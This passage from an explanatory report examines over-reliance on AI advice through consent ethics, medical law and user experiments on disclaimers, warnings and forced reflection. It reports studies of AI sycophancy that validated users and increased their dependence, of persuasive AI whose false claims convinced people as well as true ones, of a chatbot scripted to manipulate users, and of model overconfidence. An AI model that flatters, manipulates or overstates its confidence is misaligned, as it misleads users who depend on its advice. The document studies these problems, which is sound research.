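Silence could be better or worse than constant advice, depending on its timing. The program did only slightly better than constant advice, but the last row shows how much more a better program could gain. This program had an advantage over most chatbots because it received each person's opinion before choosing whether to advise. Its creators also had thousands of past cases with known outcomes.

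People also followed advice more when it came less often. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own, while those who saw it in random cases did so 68.3% of the time. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but acknowledge that other differences between the groups could have contributed. Within the random group, people who happened to see fewer estimates did adopt them more often, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). This group still scored below the people who always got advice, because following advice more readily didn't make up for the good advice they missed.

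The effect of abstention may depend on how expert people think they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

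The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that always gave advice or to one that gave no advice on two decisions. They told the second group that the AI advised only when its input would be useful, but they actually chose the two decisions at random from the third to the sixth. On those two, the AI displayed only "No advice available." Both AIs recommended a good option whenever they gave advice. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

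| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Among the self-rated experts, acceptance was 15.1 percentage points higher with the AI that sometimes abstained. Among everyone else it was 5.3 points lower, which could have been chance. In the main statistical model, abstention multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2.2 for the self-rated experts and about 0.8 for the others, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.016). The two changes almost cancel out in the average over all participants, so a company that looked only at that figure would conclude that abstention had no effect. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they reacted to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

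The advisor's abstentions seem to have kept the self-rated experts from accepting less of its advice over time. When their first decision was wrong, those with the constant advisor accepted 56.7% of its early advice and 41.4% of its later advice. Those with the abstaining advisor accepted 60.6% early and 67.2% later. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires experts because they must compare each recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), while the other participants reported no difference. But in the researchers' analysis, this reduction in effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

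The experiment can't show whether abstention makes people more selective, because the AI never gave bad advice. It also measured acceptance only after the AI had abstained, so it leaves out what people lost by having no advice on the earlier decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom probably has more in common with the 340 than with the self-rated experts. There is little reason to expect that person to be more willing to accept a chatbot's advice because it occasionally abstains.

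### Something better to do than accept

Even when an advisor is right to express doubt, doing so helps only if the person can do better than the doubtful answer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, people who rejected a model's answer were right less often than the model would have been.

This invented example shows how the placement of hedges and the available alternatives together affect a user's results. A chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and hedges 20 of its answers. Of those 20, 10 are right if it places the hedges well, and 16 are right if it places them at random. The user accepts every answer without a hedge. The table shows how many of the 100 questions the user gets right.

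| What the user does with a hedged answer | Hedges placed well | Hedges placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it anyway | 80 | 80 |
| Uses own judgement, right 40% of the time | 78 | 72 |
| Uses own judgement, right 60% of the time | 82 | 76 |
| Calls a nurse, who is right 95% of the time | 89 | 83 |

A user with poor judgement on the subject does best to ignore even well-placed hedges, unless they can call a nurse. Calling about hedged answers helps even when the hedges are random, but only because the nurse answers better than the chatbot. With random hedges, the user would gain as much by calling about any 20 answers. In practice, calling would help less with questions that nurses also find hard, and the table leaves out the cost of the call.

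A chatbot can often suggest the alternative itself. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains why each doubtful passage in a long answer may be wrong and offers ways to respond to it. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently with the system than with confidence marks alone, and found the work less demanding. The sample is very small, and the participants were checking texts within a limited budget, not making decisions about their own lives. But the same approach would suit a question about a rash. The chatbot could say, "I can't tell from a description whether this is an allergy or an infection, but a pharmacist who looks at it may be able to," so that the user knows what is in doubt and who might settle it. If it says only "I'm not sure what this is", the user has to guess what to do next.

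## What informed consent requires and what it can justify

Suppose a chatbot gives a user the odds, the uncertainties in its advice and the names of others who could help, and the user follows the advice anyway and comes to harm. Medicine has a detailed account of when it is fair to say that someone knew a risk and chose to take it, but doctors and judges developed that account for patients who let someone else act on their bodies.

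### The elements of consent

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) divides consent into seven elements, a list often shortened to five. The person must be competent to decide (competence) and free from control by others (voluntariness). The advisor must provide the information that matters to the choice, usually with a recommendation (disclosure), and the person must understand both (understanding). The person must then choose the plan and give someone permission to carry it out (authorisation).

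Doctors have often overlooked the need for the patient's permission. In a 1982 survey of US doctors that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% said that informed consent had anything to do with the patient agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the treatment, but a patient who listens to an explanation in silence hasn't authorised anything.

Beauchamp and Faden also separate two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits a plan that they substantially understand, without being controlled by others. The second is institutionally effective consent, which is any approval that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A thoughtful 15-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation that only a parent can approve under the rules. An adult who signs a form unread may satisfy the rules without autonomously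 authorising anything. Tapping "I agree" before using a chatbot shows only that the user has satisfied a rule.

### What a doctor must disclose

No doctor can tell a patient everything, so courts need a standard for what a doctor may leave out. Under the older standard, doctors had to disclose what other doctors customarily disclosed. In 1972, a US federal appeals court rejected that standard in *Canterbury v Spence*. PolyU's *Canterbury v Spence*, a Hong Kong university's summary of the case, describes the patient as a 19-year-old with severe back pain whose mother was told that the recommended operation was no more serious than any other. He later sued over permanent disabilities that he blamed on the operation.

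The court doubted that doctors had a shared custom, since patients differ so much. It also reasoned that patients could hardly decide for themselves if the profession controlled what they knew. It held that doctors must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant to the decision. A very small chance of death can meet this test, but doctors need not mention a danger that everyone knows about. The court did not require doctors to disclose whatever an individual patient would have wanted to know, because doctors can't know what each patient is thinking.

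The UK Supreme Court went a little further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this risk because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought would be against their interests. The baby was harmed during the birth. The court adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that doctors must disclose any risk they know, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. It took the addition from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and risked going blind in the other.

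The judges also explained that an advisor shouldn't wait for questions, because the people who know least about the risks are the least able to ask about them. A percentage alone can't settle whether a risk matters. If the invented preventive medicine caused a slight hand tremor in 5 in 100 people, that risk would matter more to a working pianist than to a retired lawyer. A chatbot that never asks about the user's work can't take this difference into account.

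### Treatment, decisions by others, and one's own reliance

Consent usually serves to permit what *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* calls "acts that would otherwise be rights violations". For example, a patient's consent allows a surgeon to perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault.

An AI can help with the conversation that leads to this permission. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), 376 people in the UK read the same transcript of a conversation about gallbladder surgery, attributed to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. Participants generally considered the consent valid in all three cases, but less so with the app, even though the imaginary patient had two weeks to use it and only ten minutes with either doctor. The surgeon reviewed the paperwork in every version. The researchers assume that a clinician must remain responsible, because on many philosophical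 accounts an AI can't bear moral responsibility and so can't itself "take" consent.

A patient may also have an interest in knowing whether an AI helps someone else make decisions about them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells patients that an AI has read the X-ray or how often it errs, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want clinics to disclose the AI's role and guarantee access to a human who can override it. The paper contains no data from patients, so it can't show how often staff explain the system informally. But the case for disclosure is strong under the *Montgomery* test, because a reasonable patient would probably care that no clinician looked at the result, even if they may not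 care which software processed the image.

The idea of consent fits less well when people rely on AI advice for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and then takes the medicine needs nobody's permission, because they are acting on their own body. Saying "I consent" might record that they knew the risk, or waive a complaint against the company, but it doesn't permit an act that would otherwise be forbidden.

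Some of the usual reasons for requiring consent also don't apply to chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven, and two of them, self-ownership and personal integrity, mainly explain why nobody may touch a patient without permission. Others do apply, such as protecting people from harm, supporting their control over their own lives, preventing deceit and maintaining trust. These are good reasons to inform users whether or not anyone asks for their agreement.

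Consent rules also treat acceptance and refusal differently, because only acceptance has to be informed. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a competent patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, and current practice still forbids doctors to force it on him. A similar rule for AI advice might reduce uninformed acceptance, but it would do nothing for users who reject good advice out of ignorance.

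### The argument for consent as a remedy

Someone who hopes that consent can solve the problem of over-reliance might argue as follows:

1. The chatbot told the user the benefits, the harms and the chance that its advice was wrong.
2. The user understood.
3. The user chose freely.
4. A risk taken on those terms is the user's to take.
5. The resulting reliance is therefore acceptable.

The judges in *Montgomery* gave this reasoning some support. They wanted the law to treat patients as adults capable of "accepting responsibility for the taking of risks affecting their own lives". But they said this about patients whose doctors had a duty to inform them properly, so how far it applies to chatbot users depends largely on whether a chatbot can meet the same conditions.

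### Telling users the chance of error

A chatbot's confidence may not reflect how often it is wrong. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was much higher than its accuracy in the test of invented financial and insurance documents described earlier.

An accurate figure can also mislead if it was measured in circumstances unlike the user's. A notice could accurately include the models' 94.9% success rate at naming relevant medical conditions in the Oxford trial, but this would give most users far too much confidence, since people using the models did much worse. For advice about whether to leave a job, there may be no error rate to state.

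The best reply is that people can consent to unknown risks. Ethicists generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to take a new drug before scientists know all of its side effects. A chatbot could likewise say, "Nobody has measured how often I'm right about questions like yours." This is a good answer when the error rate would be very hard to measure, but a poor one when the rate is unknown only because the company chose not to measure it, though it could have done so cheaply.

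### Whether users understand

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher, argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an act only as they understand it, and not necessarily to everything that follows from it. A user who accepts that "AI can make mistakes" hasn't automatically accepted that a chatbot may mistake the signs of meningitis for a migraine. A longer notice would cover more cases but could not cover them all, so O'Neill considers fully specific consent an illusion. She would use consent procedures to prevent deceit and coercion, and let people control how much they are told.

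The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a more practical objection in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Legislators keep requiring disclosures for loans, websites and medical treatment, but people mostly don't read them, and often can't understand or use them when they do. Better writing can't fully solve this, because there are also too many disclosures to read. Suppose a chatbot explained its limits before answering each question, and each explanation took 90 seconds to read. Someone who asked ten questions a day would spend 15 minutes a day on these explanations, or about 91 hours a year, and would surely soon stop reading them.

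Defenders of disclosure can point out that good explanations work, since decision aids nearly double the number of people with an accurate idea of the odds. The *Montgomery* judges also said that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. But the decision-aid trials mostly concerned one important medical choice at a time, so they don't show that people would read a good explanation ten times a day.

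It would therefore make sense to save full explanations for serious decisions. In medicine, a patient can already consent to a blood test by holding out an arm, while surgery requires a proper discussion. Similarly, a chatbot could answer a question about headache tablets in a sentence, but explain the risks to someone who is considering stopping their heart medicine. It would have to recognise which questions are serious, though, and this is difficult because someone asking about headache tablets may have bleeding around the brain.

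Some philosophers reply that a person who had a clear explanation and a fair chance to use it can give valid consent even if they didn't bother to understand it. Others hold that consent can be valid if people know they haven't understood and take this into account. These views may show that the company treated the user fairly, but not that the user had good reason to follow the advice.

### Persuasion and flattery

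Beauchamp and Faden require that no outside influence engineer the person's agreement. Recent AI systems are very good at getting people to agree. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed policy questions with an AI or a human trying to change their minds. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win cash prizes.

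The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

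These participants may still have been free, since changing one's mind after hearing reasons is an ordinary part of thinking for oneself. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a decision to have surgery or resign can become irreversible within a week. The experiments concerned policy and, in one case, small donations to charity. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, and a chatbot giving personal advice has no such instruction unless its developer adds one.

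The false claims are a bigger problem for consent than the persuasion. Someone who accepts advice because of a false claim they couldn't have spotted lacks the information that consent requires, however free they felt. The findings also raise a doubt about using a chatbot to explain the risks of its own advice. If more claims make a case more convincing, a long, conscientious explanation might make people more likely to accept the advice simply because it contains more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to keep such explanations short.

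Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than they deserve, works differently because the user supplies the opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

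In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI or one the researchers had modified to be less sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. The experiment compared two AIs, so it doesn't show how much either one changed people's views from what they would have been without AI.

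Seeking out a flattering friend doesn't take away people's freedom, because they usually know whether that friend always takes their side. Users may not know this about the sycophantic AI, which was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Users who want an outside opinion and get their own back have misunderstood what they are relying on. A warning might help, but participants rated the sycophantic AI more highly, which suggests that people find it hard to recognise when they are being flattered.

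### People with no affordable alternative

A choice may also seem less than free when someone has no alternative. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by phone and may be the main source of triage for people who can't easily reach a clinic. These users can technically ignore the advice, but they may have nobody else to ask.

Some philosophers hold that consent is not voluntary when every alternative is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strong counterexample, in which a rich patient will die unless she takes a drug with very unpleasant side effects. She has no decent alternative, yet it would be absurd to say that doctors may not give her the drug. One response is that an offer makes a choice involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's "your money or your life" does and the doctor's offer does not.

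By that test, a company that provides a free chatbot where there is no clinic leaves people freer than before. A government that replaces a clinic with the same chatbot and consent notice may not. In both cases, users' agreement is weak evidence that the advice is good, since people with no alternative would probably accept much worse.

### Whose risk it is

Users can accept a risk only on their own behalf. Someone with a persistent cough might accept a 5% chance that a chatbot wrongly rules out tuberculosis, but the people they live with haven't agreed to the risk of catching it. Similarly, in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, AI advice made an apology less likely, and the other people involved had no say in that advice.

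Almost every choice affects someone else. People leave jobs and marriages without the consent of everyone involved, and requiring that consent would be unbearable. So when a user acts on uncertain AI advice, something other than the user's consent must justify the risk to others. The risk may be small, for example, or the user may have taken reasonable care to check the advice.

Consent doesn't excuse careless advice either. Both courts distinguished the duty to inform patients from the duty to treat them skilfully. A patient who accepts an operation's known risk of nerve damage hasn't agreed to careless surgery.

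The two kinds of risk are harder to separate in a chatbot's error rate. Suppose a chatbot truthfully says that 20 in 100 of its answers are wrong, and routine testing would have halved that number. Ten of those errors then come with using an imperfect tool, and the other ten result from the company's carelessness. The company could reply that people may knowingly choose something cheap and rough, as they do when they ask a neighbour about a rash. That reply is fair only if users also know that half the errors were easily avoidable, which they can't learn from the error rate alone. This doesn't settle who should pay for the harm.

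### Hard cases

Some users don't want the details. *Montgomery* allows patients to decline a discussion of risks, and a user who says "spare me the numbers unless I ask" seems to be making an autonomous choice. But bioethicists are usually wary of letting patients agree in advance to whatever a doctor thinks best, and a setting that turned off all future warnings from a chatbot would come close to that. A user who skips the odds still needs to say how much a side effect would bother them, as does a patient who leaves the decision to a doctor, and the chatbot shouldn't guess the answer because the user declined to hear statistics.

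A user in distress is harder to advise. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020) explains that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes adults can make their own medical decisions. Being upset therefore doesn't by itself invalidate a choice. Doctors may withhold information that would seriously harm a patient, but both courts refused to let them do so merely because the patient might decline treatment after hearing it. A chatbot that sees only text can't easily judge whether the truth would be harmful, but it can choose what to say first. It should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before it discusses probabilities. If someone wants to resign at two in the morning after an argument, it can suggest waiting until the next day without withholding any information.

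When a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, the child bears the risk of acting on the answer. Permission therefore matters again, but the child is usually too young to give it. Parents generally have the legal authority to decide, because someone must, but they are expected to use it for the child's good. A parent therefore needs a better reason to risk following a chatbot's advice about the child's fever than about their own. They may also underestimate how much a side effect matters, because they won't feel it themselves.

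The last case meets every condition in the argument. A user with an *h* of 0.7 reads the odds of the preventive medicine and the chatbot's 80% confidence, explains them back correctly, and is under no pressure. This user should decline the medicine by the earlier arithmetic, but takes it because the chatbot recommended it. Another user, with an *h* of 0.3, taps "I agree" without reading and also takes the medicine.

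| User | Valid consent? | Net gain per 1,000 such users, in heart attacks avoided | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.7, fully informed | Yes | −11 | Over-reliance |
| *h* = 0.3, read nothing | Only as a matter of rules | +9 | Happens to suit the user |

Informed people can still make mistakes, so the informed user's choice to take the medicine doesn't prove that the side effect mattered less to them than they had said. It may have mattered less, since people do sometimes discover what they want by choosing.

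The argument's conclusion is therefore right if "acceptable" means that nobody should stop the user with an *h* of 0.7, because people are entitled to make poor decisions about their own health. But if "acceptable" means that following the advice was a good decision, the conclusion is false even though every premise is true. A company could obtain valid consent from thousands of such users and still have an over-reliance problem.

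## Disclaimers, consent steps and enforced reflection

Before a user decides whether to follow a piece of AI advice, a designer can, for example, show a disclaimer or a notice that AI was involved, require a click on "I agree", ask a question that tests understanding, or force a pause. Each of these serves a different element of consent, and some improve consent without making people better at rejecting bad advice.

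### Disclaimers on medical answers

A disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice" discloses little. It reminds users that their advisor is an AI, but omits how likely the advice is to be right, what the alternatives are and which answers to doubt.

Chatbots have largely stopped adding disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to 17 language models, three times each. They ran all the tests in early 2025, so the years below are the models' release years.

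| Released | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. It added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1.3%. Google's rate then fell to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The decline therefore looks real, but it happened at different times at different companies.

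Even older models often omitted disclaimers when answering dangerous questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that disclaimers had fallen to 1.05% of answers by 2025. That doesn't fit their other figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

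The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, since it says nothing about the model's own limits. They also used the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any warning an app shows below the chat box. The 0.97% figure is therefore probably an underestimate of how much caution users saw in 2025.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

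Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. That would help only if disclaimers change how people act. Everyone in the AI Security Institute trial read a caution about the chatbot's advice, but three-quarters of those with personal problems still reported following that advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer more directly, along with two other changes to a language model's advice. They had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from pictures, see the advice, and answer again. The changes reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more good advice, so their reliance generally didn't become more appropriate.

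Warnings may do better when they describe a specific, known weakness. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples. Most groups classified 60 samples with help from a biased AI and then 25 alone. As the title states, a warning about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias people picked up. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot about one rash, these participants had a chance to notice the pattern because they saw dozens of similar cases in a row.

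The timing of a warning also seems to matter. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and, in one version, warned users whenever it detected manipulation. Those users accepted 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while people without any warning accepted 71.7%. Briefing people about the tricks beforehand had no significant effect.

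The warned group didn't report noticing more manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged any. The warned participants may have become more cautious in general. The experiment measured compliance only with recommendations that people had reason to resist, so it can't show whether the warnings also led them to reject good advice. Each group had only about 30 people.

A label can also fail even when it is specific and well timed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Marking those products "Sponsored" made no significant difference.

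Repetition weakens warnings further. Computer security research, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also review, shows that people stop noticing a warning they see often, though changing its appearance slows this. Ignoring a constant disclaimer is also partly reasonable. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and attaches the same line to every answer, seeing the line doesn't change the 80% chance that a given answer is right. Disclaimers cost the company almost nothing, but they add clutter for users and may make them miss the one warning that matters.

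### Terms of use and consent forms

One-off consent records authorisation. The user taps a button to accept the terms, and the company can later point to them. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, tell people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. That warning has mostly disappeared from the answers themselves, and few users open the terms.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of just over a minute on a text that takes about half an hour to read. 98% of participants missed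 the clauses planted in the terms of service, including one that gave the company the user's first-born child as payment.

People may have good reason to skip these texts, since a user who objects to a clause can't negotiate it.

Consent forms for medical research ought to be much better, since an ethics committee usually reviews them and a researcher can answer questions. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined the forms for 114 trials that involved AI. They found that 58% didn't disclose what type of AI the trial used or what it was for. For 30% of the trials, the public registry also lacked a description of the AI method, so many researchers had given the registry information that they left out of the form. About 18% of the forms mentioned no risks of any kind.

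Only 14% of the forms were both short enough to read in ten minutes and written below college level. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read, although only three of the 114 trials counted as high-risk. Only one form used a picture to explain what the AI did. The forms came from a public registry, so patients may have received fuller versions or a spoken explanation.

Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements:

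- **The AI:** its type, role and autonomy, how care differs from the usual, and how patients will interact with it.
- **Risks and benefits:** clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks as prominent as the benefits, with the uncertainties and no exaggerated hope of personal gain.
- **Readability:** at most 15,000 characters, a limit on reading difficulty, and a picture tested for comprehension, with layered or interactive versions if feasible.
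- **Data:** what the researchers keep, who sees it, what happens after withdrawal, how others may use it later, and which laws apply.
- **Continuing support:** updates when the AI changes, several ways to ask questions, and staff who can explain the AI.

Three medical experts and one legal expert rated the requirements, scoring those on data highest (4.9 out of 5) and those on readability lowest (3.7). Nobody has tested whether participants understand more when a form meets the checklist. No item on the checklist explicitly requires the AI's error rate, which is a surprising omission for anyone worried about over-reliance. A form could meet the requirements by mentioning "algorithmic risks" without telling patients whether the system is wrong once in 5 cases or once in 500.

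### Telling patients that an AI was involved

A notice shown when people make a decision is more likely to reach them than one shown when they sign up. Brown and Yamoah propose telling patients about an AI's role, which they call "agent-aware informed consent", but nobody has tested this in a clinic. It would have to work for people with little formal education who may use the system only through a mobile phone, so it could not do most of what a written form can.

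People say they want such notices. Su and colleagues cite a national US survey in which more than 80% of respondents thought patients should know whenever AI plays a part in their care. Doctors might worry that patients who know AI was involved will reject sound advice.

Schaffernak (2026) tested a version of this worry in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In the first of two experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. For some, the doctor used AI only to highlight features of a scan. For others, the AI also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 in the first group and 5.00 in the second. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.62 and 5.42, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

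In the second experiment, with 570 people, a suggested diagnosis again lowered trust when the doctor looked at the scan and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor had first judged the scan alone. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. That worry is sensible, since the order of advice seemed to affect physicians in the skin-disease study described earlier.

The earlier experiments that Schaffernak reviews had mixed results on whether disclosing AI support lowers trust. A drop in trust isn't necessarily bad, because patients should trust a decision less if the AI is unreliable, but these vignettes didn't state how accurate the AI was. Disclosure alone therefore can't make reliance more appropriate. It gives patients a reason to ask about accuracy, and someone has to be able to answer them. The notice adds even less for someone who has opened a chatbot,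 because they already know that an AI is advising them.

### Asking people to explain it back

In teach-back, a clinician asks patients to repeat the important points in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. This checks whether patients understand the information, which disclosure can't guarantee.

*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures* (Glaser et al., 2020) reviewed trials of several ways to improve consent. Understanding increased significantly in 6 of 14 tests of improved written material, 15 of 27 tests of audio or video, 11 of 13 tests of interactive digital programs, and all 3 tests of a conversation with teach-back or questions and feedback. Three tests are very few, and counting significant results doesn't show how large the improvements were.

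The gains from asking patients to repeat back what they have heard may be modest. In a trial by Fink and colleagues (2010), surgeons at seven US veterans' hospitals asked some patients to do this before an operation. Those patients scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for patients who had the usual discussion. Some of the gain in such trials could also come from memory rather than understanding, since a patient can repeat "5 in 100" without knowing whether that is a lot for them.

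Checking understanding this way takes the clinician and the patient a few extra minutes each. A chatbot would save the clinician almost all of that time, because it can ask the question and mark the answer at any hour. This use is promising, but the model would have to mark answers correctly, and in the trials people did the checking. Better understanding also doesn't ensure a better choice. The informed user in the last section correctly explained the medicine's odds back and then took it against their own interests.

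### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to stop doctors from settling on the first plausible diagnosis. It supports the understanding that informed consent requires, and gives people an opinion of their own to compare with the advisor's.

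In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others had one of three forcing steps: clicking to see the suggestion, making their own choice before seeing it, or waiting 30 seconds for it.

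The table shows the results for the ingredient to remove. The third row isn't in the paper but follows approximately from the first two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

Enforced reflection cut acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. For every 100 meals, they gave about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that people relied less on correct suggestions.

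In these results, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects held for other AIs, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time (19 / 24). This estimate is rough and treats both mistakes as equally harmful. But many chatbots now exceed that accuracy on many kinds of question, so a forced pause makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

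People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like their system least. Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased the share of decisions with both ingredients right only among people who enjoy hard thinking, from 2% to 11%. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the first ingredient, so it is less certain that forcing helps one group more than the other.

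### Later successes and failures

In 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers do this to measure whether people switch answers, but Buçinca and colleagues used the same procedure to reduce over-reliance. People who ask a chatbot without first settling on an answer may therefore over-rely more than the participants in most laboratory studies.

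Later attempts have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested showing only part of an explanation, so that people had to work out the rest. In two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the complete solution worked better still. Making people work out the rest therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

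Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with questions. In their experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both may have been worse than doing one. The "what if" questions seemed more helpful to 12 other people who were interviewed, so a company that chose between the two types by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

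Forcing steps failed most clearly in a study of psychiatric emergencies. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) had 373 people judge patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the study, none of three forcing steps reduced the bias's effect on people's decisions, particularly among those who don't enjoy hard thinking. This may be because a bias shows up only across many patients, so someone thinking carefully about one case can't see that the system would have rated a different person lower.

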